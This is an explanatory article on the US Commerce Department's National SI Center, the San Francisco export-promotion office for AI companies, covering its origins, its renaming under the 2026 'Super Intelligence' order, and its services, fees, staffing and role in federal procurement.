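# The US National SI Center, the Commerce Department's Export Office for AI Companies

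## What the National SI Center is and why it was set up

The National SI Center is a US Commerce Department office in San Francisco that helps American companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) abroad. The International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce agency that promotes US exports, runs it. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the executive branch's official term for AI since 29 September 2026. The term covers all AI, including ordinary business software. Researchers use "superintelligence", one word, much more narrowly, to mean AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly every field.

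The Center is almost certainly the same body that opened in March 2026 as the National AI Center and was renamed in October. On the original web page, *National AI Center*, the International Trade Administration called the office the "primary national gateway" for American AI companies that want government help with exports. On the October version, *National SI Center* (International Trade Administration, 2026), the agency kept the phrase but changed "AI" to "SI". The new term was also appearing elsewhere in the administration. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported on 4 October that President Trump had announced a body of that name under the Director of National Intelligence. Documents and news reports from before October use the Center's earlier name.

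### Promotion and control

A company that wants to sell AI abroad may have to deal with two Commerce agencies that do very different jobs. ITA promotes sales, mainly through the Commercial Service, whose trade specialists in US cities and commercial officers abroad help companies find buyers. ITA put its reach at more than 100 US locations and 80 markets worldwide in the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

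The other agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes and enforces export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go abroad, to whom and for what use. It also issues the licenses that some exports require.

Suppose a US firm wants to sell servers full of advanced chips to a telecom operator overseas. A commercial officer in that country can tell the firm who is buying and set up a meeting. If the rules require a license for those chips and that destination, BIS decides whether the servers may ship, and the officer who set up the meeting has no power to approve them. The Center sits on ITA's side of this line. (ITA does enforce some laws of its own, but these concern matters such as unfairly priced imports.)

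In budget testimony to the Senate, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited ITA with helping Boeing, the rail equipment maker Wabtec and other companies win $244 billion in contracts with foreign public buyers in 2025, compared with $17 billion in the first year of the Biden administration. The 2025 total covers 121 contracts, which average about $2 billion each. It includes the full value of every contract ITA assisted, though the companies might have won some of them alone. The total shows that ITA has experience with very large sales to foreign governments, which is relevant to data centers, but it is weak evidence of how well the same people can help a young software company.

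### The policy behind the office

The Center grew out of two documents that the White House issued on 23 July 2025. The first was *America's AI Action Plan*, a government-wide strategy with three parts: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In the third part, which covers exports, the White House argued that the United States had to get other countries to adopt American systems, hardware and standards, as well as promote AI at home.

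The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in its archive of AI policy documents, argues that foreign demand for AI already exists, and that countries that cannot get American technology will turn to America's rivals and then depend on them. Failing to supply that demand would therefore be "an unforced error". The plan called for a Commerce program that would collect proposals from groups of companies for complete AI packages, with federal financing agencies and the State Department helping to close the deals.

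The same plan also calls for tighter export controls. It recommends looking into location-verification features on advanced chips, to check that the chips are not in "countries of concern", and closer monitoring of places where buyers might divert them, especially where BIS has no export control officer. The plan would offer American technology to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance" and shut out adversaries. The policy thus combines export promotion with export control, and Commerce has a large part in both.

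The second document was Executive Order 14320, which the government published five days later as the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program (the Exports Program), in consultation with the Secretary of State and the White House science office. The program was to support "full-stack" packages, meaning offers that cover every layer of an AI system:

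- hardware such as chips and servers, together with data storage, cloud services and networking;
- data pipelines and labeling systems;
- AI models and systems;
- security measures for those models and systems;
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or agriculture.

Under the order, each proposal must comply with US export controls and relevant BIS guidance. Packages that the Secretary selects get priority access to federal financing tools. Neither the order nor the plan's chapter on exports calls for a new office, in San Francisco or elsewhere. The decision to create the Center came later, as a way to carry out the policy.

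The emphasis on selling was a change from the Biden administration's approach, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, described as heavily reliant on controlling exports of advanced chips. That approach culminated in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, a set of proposed rules on worldwide access to computing power that angered allies and partners. Trump rescinded the framework and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. CNAS read the Action Plan as making this new approach formal strategy.

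All of this assumes that foreign adoption of American AI makes the United States richer and more secure, which is the government's view and not an established finding. In the executive order, Trump connected worldwide adoption with stronger alliances and "continued technological dominance". Lutnick made a similar case in a Commerce Department statement on 1 April 2026, saying that promoting full-stack American products strengthens economic and national security and deepens ties with allies.

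There are two claims here. The first is that a buyer who does not get American AI will get a rival's, and the second is that using American technology ties a country to the United States in some lasting way, beyond the revenue. Either could be wrong, because a buyer might go without, build its own system, or mix American chips with other countries' models and switch suppliers when a better offer comes along. The order contains no estimate of how large the benefit would be.

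The government also makes a somewhat different case to buyers. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the Exports Program as a route to national independence. He told governments that real AI sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology for their own people, and urged them not to aim for full self-sufficiency, according to *U.S. Promotes AI Sovereignty, Adoption, And Exports At India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a press release carried by the Indian broadcaster NewsX. He also said that countries using American technology could keep sensitive data within their borders, and announced that Commerce would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages it offers those countries.

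These two messages are partly compatible, since a country can run its own data center on imported chips. But the order's promised strategic benefit to Americans depends on foreign countries continuing to rely on US technology, and a buyer who takes the talk of sovereignty seriously will want to be able to stop using it.

### From program to office

ITA announced the Exports Program on 21 October 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. That was the last of the 90 days the order allowed. The announcement already included much of what later became the Center. *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the government's plans for an "integrated American AI export team", a website called AIexports.gov to connect US companies with foreign buyers, and a role for ITA's commercial officers abroad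 alongside US ambassadors.

The program was still mostly an outline. According to a legal article on Mondaq, Commerce asked industry in late October for comments on basic questions: how to define an AI "stack", who should join the groups of companies, how much foreign involvement to allow, and which kinds of federal support would be most useful. Companies had until 13 December 2025 to answer.

Six weeks later, on 28 January 2026, Bloomberg's *Commerce Department Plans National AI Center in San Francisco* (2026) cited an unnamed Commerce official as saying that the department was preparing to open a center in San Francisco and would also base AI export officials in other US cities.

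The Center opened in March, according to Moksh Jawa, Commerce's chief technology officer. He spoke on 30 July, and the government-technology outlet MeriTalk covered the talk in *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*. Jawa traced the idea for the Center to the July 2025 executive order and said its first purpose was to roll out the Exports Program. By the time of the talk, Commerce had added a second purpose, connecting AI companies with federal agencies as customers. ExecutiveGov's *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*, a trade-press report from the same week, also says the Center opened in March and names ITA as the agency that set it up.

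The exact day is less certain because Commerce's pages on the Center give no opening date. The best clue is the Copyright Alliance's event listing, *National AI Center Launch Honoring U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*. It advertised a celebration hosted by the Silicon Valley Office of Protocol on the evening of Monday 16 March in Hillsborough, a town south of San Francisco. ITA created its web page for the Center that Friday, 20 March. Both dates fit an opening in the week of 16 March, but a party in another town does not prove that the office started work that day.

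Also on 16 March, Commerce announced the next phase of the Exports Program, a call for companies to submit package proposals from 1 April. The press release does not mention the Center, but the timing matches Jawa's account, since Commerce opened an office for the program about two weeks before the program began taking proposals.

### The meeting with investors

Just before the opening, Lutnick met venture capitalists and technology companies. The Business Council for International Understanding (BCIU), a business group, hosted the meeting. Its published account names firms including the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Benchmark, Felicis, Lightspeed and NEA, and the technology companies IBM, Intel and Salesforce. The list is partial and includes none of the best-known AI developers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

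BCIU named four areas in which the Center would bring in staff and expertise from across the Commerce Department:

- export promotion;
- leadership in technical standards;
- protection of intellectual property;
- technology adoption.

This remit is wider than the one on ITA's own page, which is entirely about exports. Only the first of the four areas is plainly ITA's everyday work. Standards, for instance, belong mainly to another Commerce agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The four areas don't include export licensing, although it may matter more than any of them to a company selling advanced chips.

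The participants also discussed energy. Aydin Senkut, the founder of Felicis, said that neither the public nor the private sector could power the coming growth in computing alone. He cited Exowatt, a solar energy company in which Felicis has invested, as the sort of innovation the Center could help export. His example suggests that investors might want such an office to bring government attention to the companies they invest in, including some that do not make AI.

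BCIU's account should carry limited weight because BCIU organized the meeting, expected to keep collaborating with the Center, and wrote warmly throughout. Its article records no commitments by Lutnick or the firms. It does show that, from the start, Commerce was courting the investors behind young AI companies as well as large exporters like Boeing.

### Why San Francisco

The leading AI companies, researchers and investors are already concentrated in and around San Francisco. Jawa said the Commerce Department chose the city for the center so that it could work closely with the top companies.

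According to ITA's page, the Center's location gives Commerce "direct, real-time access" to technology companies. *The National AI Center*, a U.S. Department of Commerce page on the Exports Program's website, uses the same phrase for the companies' access to Commerce's experts. Both benefits are plausible. An official who sees AI companies every week will learn early what they want to sell and what is stopping them, and a founder can talk to that official without flying to Washington. Neither page explains why ITA's existing US offices could not do this, but it is probably because they serve exporters of every kind, while the Center deals with a single industry.

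Insurance Journal, which carried a longer version of the January news report, also placed the plan in the context of Trump's public disputes with California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the administration's recent interventions in the state's energy projects. The article did not claim that these disputes influenced the choice of city, and the concentration of AI companies is enough to explain that choice.

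The Center is in San Francisco, near the AI companies but far from their foreign buyers, so Commerce designed it to rely on the rest of the Commercial Service to reach those buyers. Its staff work with AI export specialists in other American cities and with commercial officers in foreign markets who are supposed to know which governments and companies want to buy.

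## How the National AI Center was renamed

President Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" long before Commerce opened the Center. On 23 July 2025, the day he signed the export order that led to the Center, he told an AI summit in Washington that he couldn't stand the word "artificial". According to The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI*, he said "We should change the name" and, when people laughed, added that he meant it.

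Trump returned to the subject on 22 September 2026, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that the word made the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk reported that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the new term at the Security Council the next day. Trump also asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between two names. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Trump signed the order on 29 September.

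### What the order requires

The order is number 14434 and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 2 October (volume 91, page 63129), according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The order's text, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), has four short sections, which Hindustan Times printed in full.

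Section 1 gives the reasons for the change and sets the policy. "To the maximum extent permitted by law", the executive branch must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms, which it "will not acknowledge" "in any applicable setting". Agencies can't follow the ban on acknowledging the old terms literally everywhere, because they administer statutes that contain the words "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter still advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals, filings and replies to agencies. It suggests that companies may want to keep the original wording when they cite an existing law or contract.

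Section 2 covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and "other non-statutory documents", so it applies to ITA's web page on the Center. It does not cover statutes, which a president cannot rewrite by order. Agencies also don't have to alter regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents that they issued before the order. The exemption doesn't forbid agencies from using new names for things named before the order, and Commerce has since done so.

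Section 3 defines "Super Intelligence" as anything that already counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces that provision, which covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans set. This includes spam filters and programs that recommend when to water a field. The definition does not depend on how capable a system is, so products that companies sold as AI on 28 September counted as Super Intelligence two days later without having changed.

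The last section is mostly standard legal language saying that agencies must follow existing law and stay within their budgets, and that nobody can sue to enforce the order. The order sets no penalties and puts no duties on private companies. Trump went further in a post on 8 October, saying that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY", though he did not name any punishment.

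He has also said that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), will soon make the new term mandatory. The SEC regulates companies that sell shares to the public, so such a rule could apply to many exporters. But lawyers doubt that the SEC has the power to do this, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the agency could not force companies to use particular wording. Under the September order, American exporters can still call their products AI.

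### The definition due in November

The borrowed definition was meant to be temporary. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to send him draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the capabilities described in the order's first section. The draft had to come with:

- an assessment of whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing legal definition of AI;
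- any matching changes to other statutes that mention AI;
- recommendations for further action by the president or agencies.

It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline of 28 November 2026. The order does not require the White House to publish the proposal, as Arnold & Porter point out, so he could have submitted one privately. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the September definition on 6 December. This suggests that no new definition had taken effect by then, though a draft may exist.

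A finished draft would not by itself change the September definition, which stays in force until the president takes further action or Congress passes a law. Only Congress can change the definition in the statute. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that Congress will not call AI "SI" unless it means a frontier language model that is close to, or has reached, "the high bar of super intelligence".

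The definition is difficult to draft because the order's first section describes "today's frontier systems", the most advanced models, while the working definition covers all AI. If Congress adopted a definition limited to frontier systems, the ordinary software that makes up much of the industry would no longer count as SI, and agencies would need another word for it. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal analysis, raises the possibility of a definition broader than the current one. It also notes that many contract requirements, grant programs and reporting rules rely on the existing definition, so narrowing or broadening it could affect companies that have nothing to do with frontier models.

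### One office, two names

The order does not mention the Center or give it any new powers, staff or money. The evidence that Commerce simply renamed the office comes from ITA's web page.

ITA created the page on 20 March 2026 and last changed it on 2 October, the day the order appeared in the Federal Register. The page's title now has the new name, but the banner image is still in a folder from March 2026, under a file name that includes "National AI Center". The image's text description, which screen readers read to blind visitors, is still "Picture of the National AI Center Building".

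The page's data do not show which words ITA changed on 2 October. A copy from August has the old name throughout, so ITA switched the page to the new name between then and 2 October, most likely in the few days after Trump signed the order.

The office had been open for about five months by August, when the International Trade Administration (ITA) wrote that Commerce "is establishing a first-of-its-kind government National AI Center". ITA kept the words "is establishing" on the October page when it changed the name to the National SI Center. The present tense was evidently left over from the spring, but anyone who first saw the page in October could reasonably have thought that Commerce was founding a new office.

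No statement by Commerce that it renamed the Center has come to light, so it is still an inference that the two names belong to one office. A renaming is much easier to believe than the alternative, which is that Commerce founded a second office with the same purpose and dropped the first without announcing it. The new name appears on the Center's own page, under a picture of the Center's building, and the president had just ordered this change of name for every agency website.

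The White House changed its own site in a similar way. On the day of the order, the menu beside its *Fact Sheet* (2026) still had a link called "Lead the World in AI". The corresponding page is now called *Lead the World in SI*, and it credits Trump with launching "a national SI strategy" this year. That is presumably the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which case the White House updated the term but not the date.

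### Reasons for the new term, and objections

The White House's main argument is that the old name no longer fits the technology. In the fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, the administration said that "artificial intelligence" implies "simply imitating or automating human intelligence", while current systems let people do things that were previously impossible. 1news.az's *Белый дом*, which carries long passages of the fact sheet in Russian, includes the more practical reason that the new name is supposed to keep agencies focused on expanding what the technology can do and where people use it.

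Trump's own reason is that he thinks "artificial" means fake. The word can also mean "made by people," which is true of every system the order covers. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, and the order credits American scientists with naming the field.

Critics suspect the change has more to do with public opinion. Hindustan Times described it as an attempt to improve the image of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. It cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% opposed a new data center in their community. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* objected that a new name does nothing to address these concerns. Pedro Domingos, a computer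 scientist at the University of Washington, called the name "just marketing" and said it was very much in developers' interest, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*.

The evidence about motive is circumstantial. The order contains nothing about polls or protests, and Trump was already complaining about the name in July 2025, before the 2026 rise in opposition to data centers that Tom's Hardware describes. His dislike seems genuine, but a political motive is still possible, since the backlash could explain why he acted on an old complaint when he did.

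The second objection is that "superintelligence" already meant something else. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the official term more aspirational than accurate. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said it exaggerates what AI can currently do.

People disagree about how capable the best models are, but the objection doesn't depend on the answer, because the official term also covers spam filters. The double meaning is also awkward in policy debates. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning a dangerous future technology. Under the order's definition, such a ban would cover all AI, including the products that the Center exists to sell.

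Trump sometimes seems to use the term to describe how powerful the technology is. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said in early December, adding that "we have to be a little bit careful with that."

### How agencies use the term

Giella found that officials have mostly complied, but that both terms appear on the websites of several major agencies. The State Department calls Pax Silica, an AI supply chain initiative, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 Office of Science projects in the announcement have "AI" in their names. These names are weaker evidence of carelessness because they belong to particular research projects. One project, AI-extended Interfacial Separations, would also lose its acronym, AXIS,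 if it were renamed.

Some parts of the government have gone further than changing their web pages. The Pentagon renamed its digital and AI office in November. The National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a notice that it was updating its communications "as directed". On 13 November, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights, and he replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) thought the remark was almost a joke.

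Others have been less consistent. Trump himself has slipped back into saying "AI." FBI Director Kash Patel used both terms in a single November post, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag*. The article also cites a Washington Post count in which only one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians used the new term. The order doesn't bind members of Congress, but the count suggests the term has not spread far even among the president's allies.

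The Census Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence" in its regular survey of businesses, with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence or AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that 13.9% of firms responding from 19 October to 1 November did not know whether they used the technology, up from 9.6% in the previous round. The share answering "yes" barely moved, from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "no" answers fell by almost four percentage points. Perhaps some firms that would have said "no" to AI were unsure what SI was. But the bureau's files do not show when the new wording began, so nobody can yet attribute the rise to it.

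The day after Trump signed his order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one requiring state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. A San Francisco company may therefore have to use different terms for the same product when dealing with the Center and with the state.

### Reading export documents under two names

For companies that follow export policy, the main practical problem is finding and matching documents. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns that a federal document that never mentions "artificial intelligence" may be using the new term. A company that searches only for "AI" could miss a call for proposals or a new rule.

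Commerce added to the difficulty on 16 November, when it announced a new phase of the Exports Program. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported that ITA's announcement used the new term for both the program and Executive Order 14320, the July 2025 order behind it. In 2025 the order's title contained "AI", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) also used "AI" for the program. The September order did not require Commerce to update either name, because it exempts earlier presidential actions.

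| Original name | Name in recent Commerce documents |
|---|---|
| National AI Center | National SI Center |
| American AI Exports Program | American SI Exports Program |
| *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* | *Promoting the Export of the American SI Technology Stack* |

Trump signed only one export order, though the last row could easily suggest two. The order's number is the same under both titles, so it is the safest search term.

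A single legal text can also use both terms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's account of the November export rule, refers to an old control on "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights" and, in the next sentence, to a license exception called "Artificial Intelligence Authorization". Both the control and the exception date from January 2025, when the government called the technology AI.

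Translation makes the problem worse. In English, capital letters and a space distinguish the official "Super Intelligence" from the researchers' "superintelligence". Written Chinese has neither, and IT之家 translated SI as the ordinary Chinese word for superintelligence. In one passage on export controls, it used both "advanced AI chips" and "advanced superintelligence chips" for the same hardware. The foreign buyers the Center hopes to reach are therefore among the people most likely to misunderstand its new name.

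## What the Center does for companies and federal agencies

In practice, "primary national gateway" seems to mean a first point of contact. The Center's specialists connect companies with people and services that the Commerce Department mostly had already. The International Trade Administration staffs the Center with "AI commercialization and export experts" from the Commercial Service. Neither the agency's page on the Center nor the Commerce Department's shorter one lists a service that only the Center provides, a way to apply, or a price.

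A company that comes to the Center alone doesn't get priority export license reviews, although ExecutiveGov described these as a focus of the office's export work, along with government advocacy and federal financing. The reviews are for designated consortia, the groups of companies that Commerce has selected for the Exports Program. There were 33 of these in November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Companies outside the consortia can use the Commercial Service's ordinary services, most of which cost money.

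### From first contact to an introduction abroad

A company can contact one of the Commercial Service's domestic offices instead of starting at the Center, and some of those offices have their own technology specialists. The U.S. Commercial Service's *San Jose Contact Us* page lists one person for health technology and another for AI applications, data centers, cloud services and semiconductors. Silicon Valley companies therefore have two places to ask for the same kind of help, and ITA has not explained how the Center and the San Jose office divide the work.

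ITA's website also has a chatbot for general questions about exporting. It can't give advice about a particular product or country, and ITA warns that wrong advice from the chatbot is no defense for a company that breaks export rules.

A specialist in the United States can help a company decide where to sell, but commercial officers abroad do most of the work of finding a buyer. The Commercial Service has offices in only about 40% of US embassies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. and Foreign Commercial Service* (2026). In the other embassies, generally in smaller economies, State Department economic officers do the commercial work. About 60 embassies have a formal arrangement for these officers to provide Commercial Service services. An AI company looking for a buyer in a small country may therefore deal with a diplomat who covers the whole economy.

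### Services and fees

ITA raised most of its fees on 22 July 2026 and ended its discounts for small and medium-sized companies. The table shows the main services for a company seeking a buyer, with fees from the notice in the Federal Register (2026).

| Service | What the company receives | Old fee for a small company | Fee now, all US companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Market Check | Views of up to five people or firms in the industry, and written advice on whether to pursue the market | $350 | $1,950 |
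| Contact List | 5 to 10 possible agents, distributors or partners, with no information on whether they are interested | $150 | $950 |
| International Partner Search | Up to five possible partners that have expressed interest | $750 | $2,500 |
| Gold Key Service | Meetings with up to five interested partners, which Commercial Service staff arrange and attend | $950 | $3,250 |
| International Company Profile, partial | A background report on one foreign company from public information | $150 | $1,050 |
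| International Company Profile, full | A deeper report with references, interviews with the company's principals and a site visit | $700 | $2,000 |
| Customized market research | Answers to the company's own questions about a market | $30 per staff hour | $90 per staff hour |

The fees cover staff time only. The company also pays for any translation, venues, outside contractors and transportation, including staff travel to places more than 80 kilometers or two hours from an ITA office.

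ITA gave two reasons for the change. Federal policy tells agencies to recover the full cost of services that benefit a particular customer, partly so that they don't undercut private firms offering the same services. And an independent cost study found that most standard services took more staff time than ITA had estimated in 2016.

For small companies, though, much of the increase comes from losing the discount. Large companies already paid $3,400 for the Gold Key Service, so its price fell slightly for them but more than tripled for small companies. The hourly rate for large companies stayed at $90. The U.S. Commercial Service's *User Fees Update*, a question-and-answer page, confirms that the discounts have ended and says the agency remains committed to companies of all sizes. By law, the Commercial Service must promote exports "particularly by small businesses and medium-sized businesses",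 whose fees rose most.

### Who is eligible

By law, the Commercial Service can give export help only to US exporters. It also turns down requests that conflict with US law or with federal or Commerce Department policy, according to the International Trade Administration's *Eligibility for Commercial Service Assistance*.

Some services have further conditions. To use the Gold Key Service, a company must be "export-ready", and its product must be of US origin or have at least 51% US content, according to the International Trade Administration's *Gold Key Service* page. The second condition is harder to apply to software than to a machine, because software may combine code written in several countries with a model that someone else trained. The page does not explain how to calculate the percentage in such a case, so an AI company should ask before it pays.

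Eligibility does not mean that the US government endorses a company. Describing virtual introductions, ITA writes that the government "does not endorse or vouch for" particular companies or their products. An introduction gets a company a conversation with a possible buyer, who must still judge the quality of the software.

### A hypothetical company looking for a hospital

Suppose a 15-person company in San Mateo, California, makes AI software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. It has several American customers and has never exported. The services and fees in this example are real.

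The company contacts the Center and explains what it sells. A Center specialist, perhaps joined by the health technology specialist in San Jose, discusses which countries look promising and which services might help. The company has to bring its own clinical evidence, because none of the standard services tests whether a product works. It must also find out whether each country's medical regulator must approve the software.

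The company picks one country and pays $1,950 for an Initial Market Check. Commercial Service staff ask up to five people who know the industry there, such as hospital managers and medical equipment distributors, about the product. The staff then advise the company in writing on whether to go ahead. Even this small sample could keep the company from spending a year on a country where hospitals already have a similar product.

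The advice is encouraging, so the company buys the Gold Key Service for $3,250. Embassy staff look for suitable hospitals and distributors, send them information about the software, prepare profiles of those that are interested, and arrange up to five meetings. The company's founder flies over, pays for an interpreter, and makes the sales pitch while an embassy staff member sits in. The founder could have stayed home and used a partner search with virtual introductions, but the fee for that is slightly higher, at $3,300.

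One private hospital group wants to continue. Before negotiating, the company pays $2,000 for a full International Company Profile. Staff visit the group, interview its principals, contact references, and report on its finances and reputation. The company uses the report to judge whether the group is likely to pay its bills.

If the buyer were a public hospital choosing among several bids, the company could also ask ITA's Advocacy Center for help. Commerce created that office in 1993 to coordinate government support for American companies competing against foreign firms for international contracts (International Trade Administration, 2026). US officials might then raise the bid with the foreign government. The company would still have to write the bid and offer a product and price that the hospital wants.

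Commerce's help with the sale mostly ends there. The company negotiates the contract, gets the software approved, follows the country's rules on patient data, connects its product to the hospital's scanners, and trains the doctors. It must also ask BIS whether US export rules require a license.

The market check, meetings and background report cost the company $7,200 in fees, plus travel and other expenses. Before 22 July it would have paid $2,000, and a large company would have paid $6,700. The new total is still small compared with the value of many hospital contracts, but the company has to pay it without knowing whether it will win one.

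### What makes a foreign buyer "trusted"

The Center's stated job is to connect American companies with "trusted foreign buyers", but neither of its official web pages defines the term. The Commerce Department's March press release on the Exports Program also uses the term without defining it. An ExecutiveGov article called the buyers "vetted", which suggests a formal check, but the article does not describe one.

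The nearest published guidance is in the rules of the Exports Program. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* reports that when Commerce selects a package, it considers national security, including export controls, cybersecurity and how customers will use the technology. Each proposal must name at least one target country or region. A foreign company can join a consortium unless it is located in a "country of concern" or is owned or controlled by people or companies from one. The only country of concern is China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

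Those rules apply to sellers and their packages. They suggest that the Center would not introduce a company to a Chinese buyer, but they don't cover how it would choose between two buyers in, say, Malaysia. An International Company Profile can show that a firm is solvent and has a good reputation, but such a firm might still resell advanced chips to someone US rules bar from having them. That risk hardly matters for the hypothetical hospital, but it would be one of the main things to check when a data center orders thousands of chips.

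### Legal authority, staff and budget

No published document names a law that creates the Center. Its on-site experts come from the Commercial Service, so its export work presumably rests on section 4721 of title 15 of the US Code, *United States and Foreign Commercial Service*, which directs the Secretary of Commerce to establish that service within ITA. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress has generally left the details of running the service to the administration. Even the much older Advocacy Center has no statute of its own. A future secretary could therefore probably close or move the Center without a change in the law.

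The International Trade Administration (ITA) does not name a director for the Center on its pages, or give a staff count or budget. The senior official above the Center's export staff is David Fogel, who became head of the Commercial Service on 15 October 2025. When he took office, ITA said in its press release *David L. Fogel Sworn In as Assistant Secretary of Commerce* (2025) that the Service had "more than a thousand trade professionals".

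Budget documents give a lower number. Global Markets, the ITA unit that includes the Commercial Service, had the equivalent of 678 full-time employees in fiscal year 2024. The press release may include people the budget leaves out, such as some local staff abroad. The following figures come from the Congressional Research Service's April report. US fiscal years start in October, so fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026.

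| Fiscal year | ITA funding from Congress | ITA staff (full-time equivalent) | Global Markets staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $613 million | 1,634 | 888 |
| 2024 | $611 million | 1,355 | 678 |
| 2025 | $611 million | 1,213 | not given |
| 2026, president's request | $420 million | 1,085 | 313 |
| 2026, outcome | $562 million | 1,297 | not given |
| 2027, president's request | $420 million | 1,091 | not given |

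ITA lost about a quarter of its staff between 2023 and 2025, although its funding barely changed. The 2026 staff figure suggests a partial recovery, but the report came out halfway through that fiscal year, so the number may have changed since.

For 2026, Trump asked Congress to cut Global Markets' funding and staff by more than half from 2024 levels. Congress refused most of the cut and reduced ITA's total funding by 8%. It also let ITA use up to $20 million from user fees, up from $12 million the year before, which gave the agency another reason to raise its prices. For 2027, Trump again asked for $420 million, a quarter less than Congress provided for 2026.

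These requests seem to conflict with the plan for the Center, which depends on the wider network. The hypothetical company needed one or two people in California but a whole team at the embassy, and cutting the embassy team would leave the Center with fewer people to refer companies to. AI exporters might lose less help than sellers of other products, because the 2026 request aimed to "realign" the network with national security and the administration's priorities, which include AI.

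Little is known about the Center's resources, which is not unusual. Congress's own researchers had trouble finding basic information about the Commercial Service, including how it divides its staff and how many businesses want its help. In its report on the 2026 spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee told ITA to provide a detailed spending plan for Global Markets, with a staffing assessment and justification for any new offices. The Center opened during that fiscal year, so the plan should cover it if ITA counts the Center as part of Global Markets.

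### A second job: selling to the US government

In his talk on 30 July, Moksh Jawa, Commerce's chief technology officer, said the department was now "hyper-focused" on the Center's second purpose, connecting AI companies with federal agencies. He wanted the San Francisco office to be "a top-of-funnel or evaluative office", MeriTalk reported. That is, it would meet many AI companies and pick out those that federal agencies might want.

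Jawa named the General Services Administration (GSA) as the partner. GSA buys goods and services on behalf of other agencies and oversees more than $116 billion in federal contracts, according to GSA. It already has two main ways of getting AI to agencies:

- **USAi** is a shared platform where federal employees can try models from several companies.
- **OneGov** is a set of deals that GSA negotiates for the whole government, so that each agency doesn't have to bargain separately.

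OneGov has made it very cheap for agencies to start using the best-known models. Agencies could get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for $0.47 to $1 each under introductory offers that were due to expire in September, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. By May, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, making it available to about 3.4 million people. The GSA official who gave these figures also said prices would eventually rise.

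Small companies have found it harder to sell to federal agencies. GSA reached its first direct OneGov agreement with a small business only in October 2026, more than a year after it launched USAi. MeriTalk's *GSA Strikes First OneGov Deal With Small Business for AI Platform* notes that earlier agreements had mostly gone to large firms such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, the hypothetical stroke-detection company might need the Center's San Francisco office to introduce it to GSA. The Center could learn what the software does, suggest it to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, and explain to the founder how federal buying works.

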